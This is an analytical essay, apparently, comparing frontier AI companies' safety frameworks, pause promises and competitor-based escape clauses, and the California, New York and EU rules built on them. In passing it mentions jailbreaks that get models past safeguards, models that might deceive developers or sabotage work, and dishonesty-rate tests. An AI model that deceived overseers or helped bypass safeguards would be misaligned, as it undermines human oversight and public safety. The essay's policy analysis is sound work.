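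A new threshold covered AI systems that speed up AI research. A model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, defined as two years of average progress within one year. Anthropic estimated that computing power for leading models had grown about 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, and that better algorithms had been worth another 2.8 times. It informally guessed that improvements after training had been worth roughly 3 times. Multiplied together, these give about 35 times a year, or about 1,200 times over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

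Version 2.0 gave Anthropic a way to avoid a pause if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were quicker to set up, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model from use, and if the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also not train any model as capable or more capable until it met the ASL-3 security standard. Deleting the weights was a harsher penalty than anything version 1.0 had made automatic, but Anthropic expected to need it rarely.

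### Two escape clauses

Anthropic also rewrote the clause about other developers. Version 1.0 allowed for a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions in a "situation of extreme emergency". The example was a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause "imminent global catastrophe if not stopped". AI also had to be useful in defending against that actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities and would make its case public as far as it could.

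Under version 2.0 the other developer no longer had to be a bad actor. It was enough that "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards, and that this posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards in response. If it did, it would have two duties:

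- It would "acknowledge the overall level of risk posed by AI systems (including ours)".
- It would "invest significantly" in making a case to the US government for regulation that would bring the risk down to acceptable levels.

Anthropic attached this clause as a footnote to the procedure for changing the policy. That procedure required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, and required Anthropic to publish the new text before it took effect. The company therefore couldn't use the clause in secret. But it no longer had to consult a government beforehand, and unlike METR's clause, this one didn't require Anthropic to try everything else first, so it could lower its safeguards on the same day it started lobbying.

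The reasoning had changed even more than the conditions. Version 1.0 excused Anthropic only if its AI was needed to stop someone else. Version 2.0 excused it because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This argument relies on marginal risk, the danger a developer adds to what others already impose, rather than absolute risk, the total danger from the developer's own models whatever others are doing. In 2023, Anthropic had explicitly refused to count other companies' language models when it judged the danger of its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that a rival's catastrophic risk did not make its own acceptable.

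For the thresholds themselves, Anthropic still compared its models with the world of 2023. A rival's recklessness therefore couldn't make an Anthropic model count as harmless, but it could allow Anthropic to protect a dangerous model less well. Williams and Freund point out that this gives a company a reason to argue that its marginal contribution is small even when it isn't. Several companies could also make this argument about each other at the same time.

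Anthropic left the clause unchanged in version 2.2. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), an essay on the later rewrite, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A critic replied under the essay that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with Karnofsky's admission.

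### May 2025

The rule about the burden of proof led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The company could no longer make the required case about one risk, that a model would help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. In 2023, Anthropic had guessed that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and they did so after twenty months.

A long period of doubt followed, as the 2024 footnote had described. By February 2026, even a randomised controlled trial that Karnofsky calls well-resourced had not settled the question. The new rule deserves credit for making Anthropic act in those months, when a policy triggered only by proof of danger would have required nothing of it.

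Two months earlier, in version 2.1, Anthropic had added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It had also split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and AI R&D-5, for the dramatic acceleration. It expected the new weapons threshold to require ASL-4 protections but put off specifying them, so it still had not set out the full safeguards for these thresholds when it activated ASL-3.

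On 14 May 2025, the same month as the activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal the model's weights. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 covered only "basic" insider risk and excluded every "sophisticated" insider.

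Anthropic defined "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has no ongoing or temporary access, while a sophisticated insider has ongoing access or can request temporary access. The change, which Anthropic called a minor revision, meant that the standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to commit it, whether or not a foreign state was behind them.

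It is hard to know how much the change mattered in practice. Karnofsky writes that some people at Anthropic had thought the aim was to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he thinks would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". Others had thought the standard was lower, and he thinks the company probably met that one even without some of the measures it had worked hardest on. On his account, Anthropic clarified a confused target. But it chose the easier reading in the month when it needed to meet the standard, and failing to do so could have halted training. Critics of voluntary promises had predicted changes of this kind.

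### What the policy changed inside the company

Karnofsky gives the most detailed public account of how the promise affected Anthropic's conduct. He began advising on the policy about a year after its adoption, worked on it full-time from January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. He therefore knew the old policy unusually well and had an interest in showing that it needed replacing.

Karnofsky is most confident about the policy's effect on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate systems that screen for dangerous uses, largely because the policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers who wanted exemptions or whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked.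 Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy, because many busy departments had to cooperate and the public goal gave them a reason to.

The critic who commented on Karnofsky's essay doubts that this achieved much. The critic argues that someone willing to spend about ten hours can jailbreak basically any model, and that ten hours is a tiny part of a biological weapons project. The critic also says they thought about the question for only about five hours and may have missed recent progress. Even if the critic is right, Anthropic may have kept its ASL-3 promise, because version 2.0 required only that attackers be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability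 to cause harm. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster and focus on protecting model weights. One measure limited egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the company's systems. Weights are very large files, so a low limit makes them slow to steal. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that such projects drew attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

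Explaining its safeguards in writing also seems to have helped. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Staff who later wanted to weaken a protection were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next version. The benefit was modest, but it required no pause and little effort.

Karnofsky's main criticism of the policy is that it put pressure on judgements about the next thresholds. He and others understood ASL-4 to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had crossed AI R&D-5 or the higher weapons threshold could therefore have done the company great harm. He describes "an enormous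 amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders can't easily check this, and people under such pressure are not the best judges of whether they gave in to it.

Anthropic made one of these judgements partly in public. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. In May 2025, when it had similar difficulty ruling out a weapons threshold, the company acted as though its model had crossed that threshold. This time it held that the model was below AI R&D-4, but published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. The practical difference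 was small, because crossing AI R&D-4 would have required ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals, and the sabotage report covered some of the same material.

The critic had earlier told Anthropic employees that the requirement to protect model weights against states was unachievable, and that the company would change the standard before having to meet it. By the critic's account, the employees dismissed the warning and said they were ready to pause. Karnofsky now says that the goals attached to the higher thresholds "were not close to achievable". He adds that even when he first promoted these policies, he thought such protection would be impossible if powerful AI arrived very soon. He had hoped that agreeing on the goal would still be useful and that people would eventually "figure something out".

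### Whether the promise ever delayed a model

Anthropic appears never to have delayed a model under versions 1.0 to 2.2, though the evidence is indirect. Neither its log of policy changes nor Karnofsky's essay mentions a delay. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes in its introduction a developer that pauses to build safeguards while others continue without strong ones, and says this situation "has not yet arisen".

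That statement would rule out a long pause more clearly than a short one. Anthropic might not have thought it covered holding back a finished model for a few weeks while engineers completed a safeguard. The policy also didn't guarantee that outsiders would hear about such a delay. Under version 2.0, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its assessments when it released a model. If it kept a model private, it expected to share the details with a US government body instead.

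A promise to pause can also work without a pause, if a developer builds the safeguards in time because it fears having to stop. The jailbreak classifiers are some evidence that this happened at ASL-3. The insider footnote suggests that Anthropic also met the deadline partly by lowering its own requirements. Karnofsky thinks the policy was effective mostly because employees knew that leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anything that endangered the goal met resistance inside the company. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The company never faced the hardest test, in which it knows that a model is dangerous, lacks the safeguards and has a competitor close behind.

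### Both clauses in the test scenario

Suppose Developer A follows version 1.0 and faces that test in month 0 without the required security safeguards. It must stop training and lock down the weights, and its four-month lead starts to shrink. B's release in month 6 is reckless, but B is an ordinary company and not obviously a "clearly bad actor". A would also have to show that global catastrophe was imminent and that its own AI would help prevent it. One careless release probably doesn't meet that standard, so A stays paused until its safeguards are ready in month 9. If A lacks only the safeguards for use, it can keep training but can't release the model before month 9.

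Under version 2.0, A would look for interim measures first. If it could block every dangerous answer, or offer the model with its knowledge of biology removed, it might release a reduced version long before month 9 and never need the escape clause. If no interim measure were good enough, A would have to withdraw the model from use. If the problem were security, it would also have to delete the weights and stop training any model as capable.

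The escape clause becomes available when B is "on track to imminently pass" the threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not define "imminently." A natural reading would make the clause available in month 3, but a company eager to continue might argue for month 0, when B is four months behind. To use the clause, A would need its board's approval and would have to change its policy publicly, admit the overall level of risk, and begin lobbying in earnest. It wouldn't have to wait for the lobbying to succeed.

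But the clause's justification doesn't hold that early. The public has no access to the dangerous capability until B releases its model in month 6, so if A released its model in month 4 or 5, it would be the first to provide that access and would add a lot to the risk. The justification is much stronger from month 6, because anyone A turns away can go to B. A could then lower its requirements for both training and release, three months before its safeguards are finished. Under version 1.0, it would still have to wait.

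## From the Seoul pledge to legal duties

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised not to build or release a model in certain circumstances. The companies were Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI and Cohere; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined later. The promise was voluntary, but it turned an idea that a few developers had tried into something close to an industry norm, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on the resulting documents.

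### What the companies promised in Seoul

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company would develop and deploy its models further only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigations could keep the risks below the thresholds.

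The Seoul pledge has no exception based on what competitors do. On paper, this made it stricter than Anthropic's own policy at the time, which had an emergency clause about a reckless bad actor. Five months after Seoul, Anthropic replaced that clause with a much looser one covering any other frontier developer. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause on relaxing its safeguards if a rival does. Neither company withdrew from the pledge.

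They may not have needed to, because the pledge gives signatories wide discretion. The companies set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments "as appropriate". They can define a threshold by what a model can do, or by estimates of risk, the context of deployment or "other relevant risk factors". A company could therefore set its threshold by marginal risk. If a rival then acted recklessly, the company could release a more dangerous model without crossing its own threshold, and it would never have to invoke an exception.

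The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain their reasons in public updates. This allows a signatory to delete its pause promise. The pledge names no body to judge the explanation and sets no penalty for failing to give one.

The UK government said in a press release that the companies had committed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". This summary is fair, but it omits that each company decides what is sufficient.

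The pledge's one deadline was for companies to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, and publication is the easiest part of the pledge to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, ten months after the summit. Ten of them were original signatories. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were not on the list. This doesn't prove that all six broke the pledge, because METR may not count every document that a company would call a framework. But any signatory that had still published nothing by December had missed the deadline.

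### Who promises to stop, and what they would stop

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks and quoted the passages where it found them. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

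METR recorded whether a passage was present but did not score how strong it was. For example, it credited NVIDIA with conditions for halting development because of a sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", although NVIDIA does not say there what would make a pause necessary. But METR did not list Magic, a company that builds coding models, among those with conditions for halting deployment, even though Magic writes that it will require safeguards before making a dangerous model widely available.

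The following table is based on the wording that METR quotes, except for Google DeepMind and Meta, which rewrote their frameworks in April 2026. It omits Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer | Release | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Pauses if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Pauses on the same condition |
| G42 | Restricts release if safeguards for use fall short | Pauses if security falls short |
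| Meta | Releases only with validated safeguards | Continues only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind | Releases only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable | Continues without safeguards for use, if it judges security adequate |
| Magic | Requires safeguards before wide release | Delays or pauses "in the worst case" |
| Amazon | Withholds the model until safeguards are adequate | No promise |
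| xAI | Releases only if the model meets limits on set tests | No promise |
| Naver | "Should only" release with safeguards that have proven effective | No promise |
| NVIDIA | No promise | Mentions a pause "when necessary" |
| Cohere | No promise | No promise |

Microsoft makes the plainest promise. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation methods catch up. The promise does not mention competitors, but it depends on what "sufficiently" means, although Microsoft narrows that elsewhere by aiming to reduce a model's risk to "medium", one of four levels it defines for each kind of danger.

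G42's promise is the closest to METR's 2023 blueprint. If G42 can't achieve the necessary protection against misuse, it must restrict the model's deployment, and if it can't achieve the necessary security, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. G42 also has an unusual shortcut: it presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model does worse on relevant public tests than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below it. This is a sensible rule for a company behind the frontier, but it means that G42 is unlikely to face its own pause rule before another developer has faced the same problem. METR places G42 and Magic among the companies that have put off intensive testing until their models approach frontier performance, so some of the firmest wording on halting development comes from companies that are not in the lead.

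Amazon promises only to hold back a finished model. If its tests show that a model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards can't appropriately reduce the risk, Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has better safeguards. This commitment doesn't stop Amazon from training a more capable successor in the meantime. According to METR, this can be a serious gap because someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, and because some problems, such as a model that deceives its developer, may only be detectable and fixable during training.

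xAI is the most exact about release and shows what exactness can miss. It will release a system only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. For loss of control, its criterion is a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. Two outsiders with the test would agree on whether xAI had kept either promise. But the first number measures how often the model refuses, which says little about someone who uses a jailbreak, and a model that was dishonest in 49 percent of the test's cases would meet the second. Microsoft's vague standard could turn out stricter than xAI's precise one, or much weaker, and no outsider can tell in advance.

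### The rewrites of April 2026

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises, especially on pausing deployment, without adding anything in return. Meta published a new framework six weeks after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed nine days later. The timing doesn't show that either company copied Anthropic, and neither revision only weakens that company's commitments.

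In its earlier framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Its table of measures listed "Stop development" for critical risk and "Do not release" for high risk. In version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the same two entries are "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

The conditions attached to the new labels are stricter than the labels suggest. At the critical level, Meta will continue development only once it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A company that followed this literally would still have to stop if it lacked the safeguards. Meta has turned a prohibition with an implied exception into a permission with a stated condition, and the two can be logically equivalent. In practice, though,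 I expect an engineer told to stop would behave differently from one told to develop with mitigations.

The table's condition for development, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", is also looser than the text's, and Meta does not say which prevails.

Other changes make Meta's framework tougher. Under the old version, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack or other threat scenario, so Meta could have argued that a model did not qualify if a rival's model already enabled the same scenario. The new version requires only that continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. Meta has also added loss of control to the dangers it covers, promised a report on its risk assessment with each major release, and begun work on a protocol for employees to report violations confidentially. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and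 Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the result "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description is defensible for the triggers and the reporting, but harder to defend for the promise to stop.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is the clearest example of a policy that takes account of rivals without an escape clause. When the company decides whether it can release a model with a dangerous capability, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may likewise judge the security of a model's weights adequate if that security matches or exceeds what other developers give similarly capable models.

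Anthropic's old escape clause required a public change of policy and an admission about the overall level of risk. Google DeepMind does not have to announce anything, because a comparison with rivals is part of its ordinary assessment and nothing has been suspended. Its stated reason is that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI capability research teams, Google DeepMind recommends very strong security but stresses that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take this on.

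The comparison matters more for release than for training, because Google DeepMind has promised little about training. It requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Only inadequate security could halt training, and the company can judge security by what its rivals do. It must complete its full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external release, but the training run that produced those capabilities may be over by then.

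Parts of the same version are stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes a new set of lower thresholds that trigger an assessment before a risk becomes severe, and a higher security standard for models that people could misuse. Google DeepMind also removed the words "for example" from its description of acceptable risk. In the previous version, as METR quoted it, a model's risk was acceptable "if, for example," the company had taken certain measures. The new version has only "if", which makes those measures conditions rather than illustrations.

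### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement, and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and reviews the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

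None of these duties requires a developer to stop. A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing a process that always ends in release, as long as the description is true. But a developer that puts a pause promise in its framework has a legal duty to keep it, which no company had in 2023. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a leading developer, though a finding that it had broken its own safety rules would harm it more in other ways.

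A developer can also lawfully delete the promise. It must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. SB 53 sets no test for a good justification, so "our competitors are not pausing" would apparently be enough. Its timing rule is also weaker than the one in Anthropic's 2024 procedure, which required the company to publish a new version before it took effect. Under SB 53, a developer could delete its promise, resume training the next day and explain the change a month later.

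The law requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. State officials may therefore learn about a dangerous model that the developer has never released, but this provision gives them no power to make the developer stop using it.

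Williams and Freund count New York's RAISE Act among the laws that companies' frameworks helped to shape. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's law, so it probably also lets a developer remove a pause promise but requires it to publish the change and its reasons.

### Two documents instead of one

The effect of a legal duty to follow "the framework" depends on which document counts as the framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a compliance framework for its statutory obligations that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also published a separate legal framework in May 2026. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

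OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of the California law. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI is less direct about development. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which implies that a model with unacceptable risk may not be, but OpenAI doesn't say that it would stop developing such a model.

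OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly requires the company to halt development of models with "critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. If California's duty to comply covers only the separate document that OpenAI has designated, the company's firmest pause promise has no legal force there, and OpenAI could remove it without the justification that SB 53 requires. A court might disagree, particularly if a company advertised the voluntary promise while breaking it. Still, companies have a reason to keep their legal frameworks modest and put more ambitious commitments in other documents.

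A more charitable explanation is that a company will put less in a document if it can be penalized for anything the document says, and a separate voluntary policy lets it set goals it isn't sure of meeting. OpenAI gives a reason of this kind. It says that it uses the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, and that the framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. Both explanations can be true. Readers now have to read two documents to learn what a developer must do and what it only intends to do.

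OpenAI will present material updates to its legally required safety framework to a safety committee of its foundation's board. It will publish the changes and their justifications within 30 days, following California's timetable.

### The European rule on proceeding

The European Union comes closest to having a rule about stopping. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

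Measure 4.2 of the Code, which METR reproduces, allows signatories to proceed with the development, marketing or use of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must take appropriate measures to make them acceptable "prior to proceeding". The measure therefore covers training as well as release. It contains no exception for developers whose rivals do not pause. In METR's comparison, Amazon, xAI and Naver had no condition for halting development. Any developer without such a condition would take one on by signing the Code.

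The weak point is again the definition of acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines its own risk tiers based on what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that its model has not yet reached. OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for most dangers. In its highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model with suitable tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Reaching a tier does not by itself make the risk unacceptable, because safeguards also count. OpenAI also relies on "a holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

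A signatory can delete a pause promise from its own framework, but Measure 4.2 still applies to it while it remains a signatory. The developer must record how and why it changed the framework and give the new version to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can therefore compare the full old and new texts, while outsiders may have to rely on the company's summary. OpenAI, for example, calls its Frontier Governance Framework the "publicly available summary" of its framework for European purposes.

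California thus requires a company to keep whatever promise it has made, while Europe gives signatories a promise whose wording they can't change but lets them define which risks are unacceptable. A strict regulator could make good use of the European rule by asking a developer why it now accepts a risk it would once have called unacceptable, though a lenient one would accept the developer's paperwork without question.

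### The Seoul pledge in the test scenario

Suppose that developers A and B both signed the Seoul commitments, and that A set a threshold at the dangerous capability its model reaches in month 0. A has to withhold the model until its safeguards are ready in month 9, because it may go further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. This holds even though the pledge forbids a model only if mitigations "cannot be applied", and A's could be applied after nine months. As under METR's blueprint, A should also stop training if the missing safeguard is security, but it could reasonably continue training without releasing the model if it lacks only protection against misuse by customers.

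None of this changes when B reaches the same capability in month 4. If B set a threshold at that capability, it breaks its own pledge when it releases its model without safeguards in month 6. If B set its threshold higher, the release is consistent with its pledge, even though it gives the public the dangerous capability. A can complain in either case, but no one is responsible for ruling on the complaint.

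The pledge gives A no excuse to follow B. A can still revise its approach and publish its reasons, as easily in month 0 as in month 6, without lobbying for regulation or telling a government that its own work is unsafe. If A had defined its threshold by added risk, as Google DeepMind does when assessing releases, it wouldn't need a revision. As with Anthropic's 2024 escape clause, A's case for release would be weak until B released its model in month 6, but A could then release its own three months before the safeguards are ready.

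The laws change A's position only slightly. If A's framework under California law contains the promise to stop, A must keep the promise or amend it. If it amends the promise in month 0, it has until month 1 to publish a justification. If A has signed the European Code, it must make the risk acceptable before it proceeds with development, release or use, whatever B does. To release in month 6, A would have to change its definition of acceptable risk. B's unprotected model would already be on sale when the AI Office received the new definition.

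## OpenAI's 2025 clause on relaxing safeguards if a rival does

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Marginal risk" to version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. The section lets the company require weaker safeguards if another frontier developer has built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The Seoul pledge, which OpenAI signed in May 2024, makes no exception for what competitors do.

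### Two thresholds and one final decision

The framework covers severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly worsens an existing danger and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

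| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
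| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research at a superhuman level, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The High threshold mainly restricts release. OpenAI can keep training a High model as long as it protects the weights well enough, but before deploying the model it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, these safeguards include protection against malicious users. A model with High cyber ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely in-house. For self-improvement, OpenAI lists only security controls.

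OpenAI's requirements for models at the Critical capability threshold cover development as well as deployment. OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying safeguards is much quicker than building them, but OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a written plan shouldn't be enough to restart training. In April 2025, OpenAI had not written the Critical standard. It said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

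The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework requires, encourages, allows or prohibits. The conclusion in its title is hard to dispute on the framework's wording alone, because one person can accept whatever risk is left. The board is the only check on that person, and OpenAI says only that the board "may" reverse a decision.

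### What OpenAI must do before lowering a safeguard

OpenAI published two versions of the clause on the same day. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the trigger is a rival that "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework itself has a wider trigger, since it also covers a rival that only develops such a system. In both versions the event must already have happened, and OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it. OpenAI can then adjust the level of safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, on three further conditions:

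- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back up this claim.

Anthropic's 2024 clause, by contrast, could be used once a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. This can help a developer keep its lead by letting it act before the rival catches up. But the developer has to make a forecast about someone else's unreleased model, and it benefits if that forecast is alarming. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, so OpenAI would find it much harder to invent a release than to exaggerate a rival's progress.

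If OpenAI waits for a rival's release, it can't use the clause to protect a lead, because the rival will already have the dangerous ability. OpenAI could try to act earlier by relying on the word "develop", but it would need solid evidence about a model the rival is keeping private.

The other conditions are weaker than they appear. OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningfully" and decides for itself what counts. In its public acknowledgement, it need not name the rival or admit that its own model is unsafe. METR's 2023 clause would have required that admission. OpenAI also has no stated duty to restore the old safeguards, even if the rival withdraws its model a month later.

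OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary safeguard reviews. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other developers protect their models. None of the three conditions applies to this step. If a rival released a model with weak safeguards, OpenAI's existing safeguards could therefore seem sufficient without any formal adjustment or announcement.

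Google DeepMind's comparison with other public models works much like this ordinary review, though Google DeepMind's security only has to match that of its rivals. Meta's old "uniquely enable" test considered rivals earlier, when Meta decided whether a model was dangerous enough to need safeguards at all. Neither company had a formal clause like OpenAI's, which requires OpenAI to announce any relaxation of its safeguards and keep them more protective than the rival's.

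### Adding a little to a large risk

OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Refusing a terrorist's request achieves little if a competitor's model will answer it. The safeguards still cost money and block some harmless requests, such as a vaccine researcher's questions about a virus, so keeping them at full strength could do more harm than good.

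The trouble starts when several developers reason this way. Take some invented numbers. A rival's unprotected model creates a 3 percent chance of catastrophe this year. A second developer relaxes its safeguards, releases a similar model and adds 0.3 percentage points. The total is now 3.3 percent, and the second developer can truthfully say that more than nine-tenths of the risk comes from someone else. But if ten developers each add 0.3 points, they add 3 points between them and double the original risk. (The exact total is slightly under 6 percent if the dangers are independent, because more than one catastrophe could happen in the same year.)

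The excuse also becomes easier to make as the danger grows, if each developer compares its own contribution with the risk that already exists. The first developer to follow the rival raises that risk by a tenth. The tenth developer adds the same 0.3 percentage points to a risk of 5.7 percent, raising it by only about a twentieth.

Developers could avoid this by sharing one limit. If all those who followed the rival could together add no more than 0.5 points, one developer could go ahead and the second would have to refrain. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could have a similar effect if OpenAI counted the other companies likely to copy its decision, but the clause does not require it to.

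The figure of 0.3 also assumes that most people who want to do harm can switch from one model to the other. This is plausible if both models are on sale and can provide the same information, but less so if the rival's model is weaker, costs far more or is available only to a few customers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a company can withdraw a model it offers through its own servers if people clearly misuse it. A rival's release of a model on its own servers may therefore be only a temporary reason to relax safeguards, whereas a rival can't take back weights it has published.

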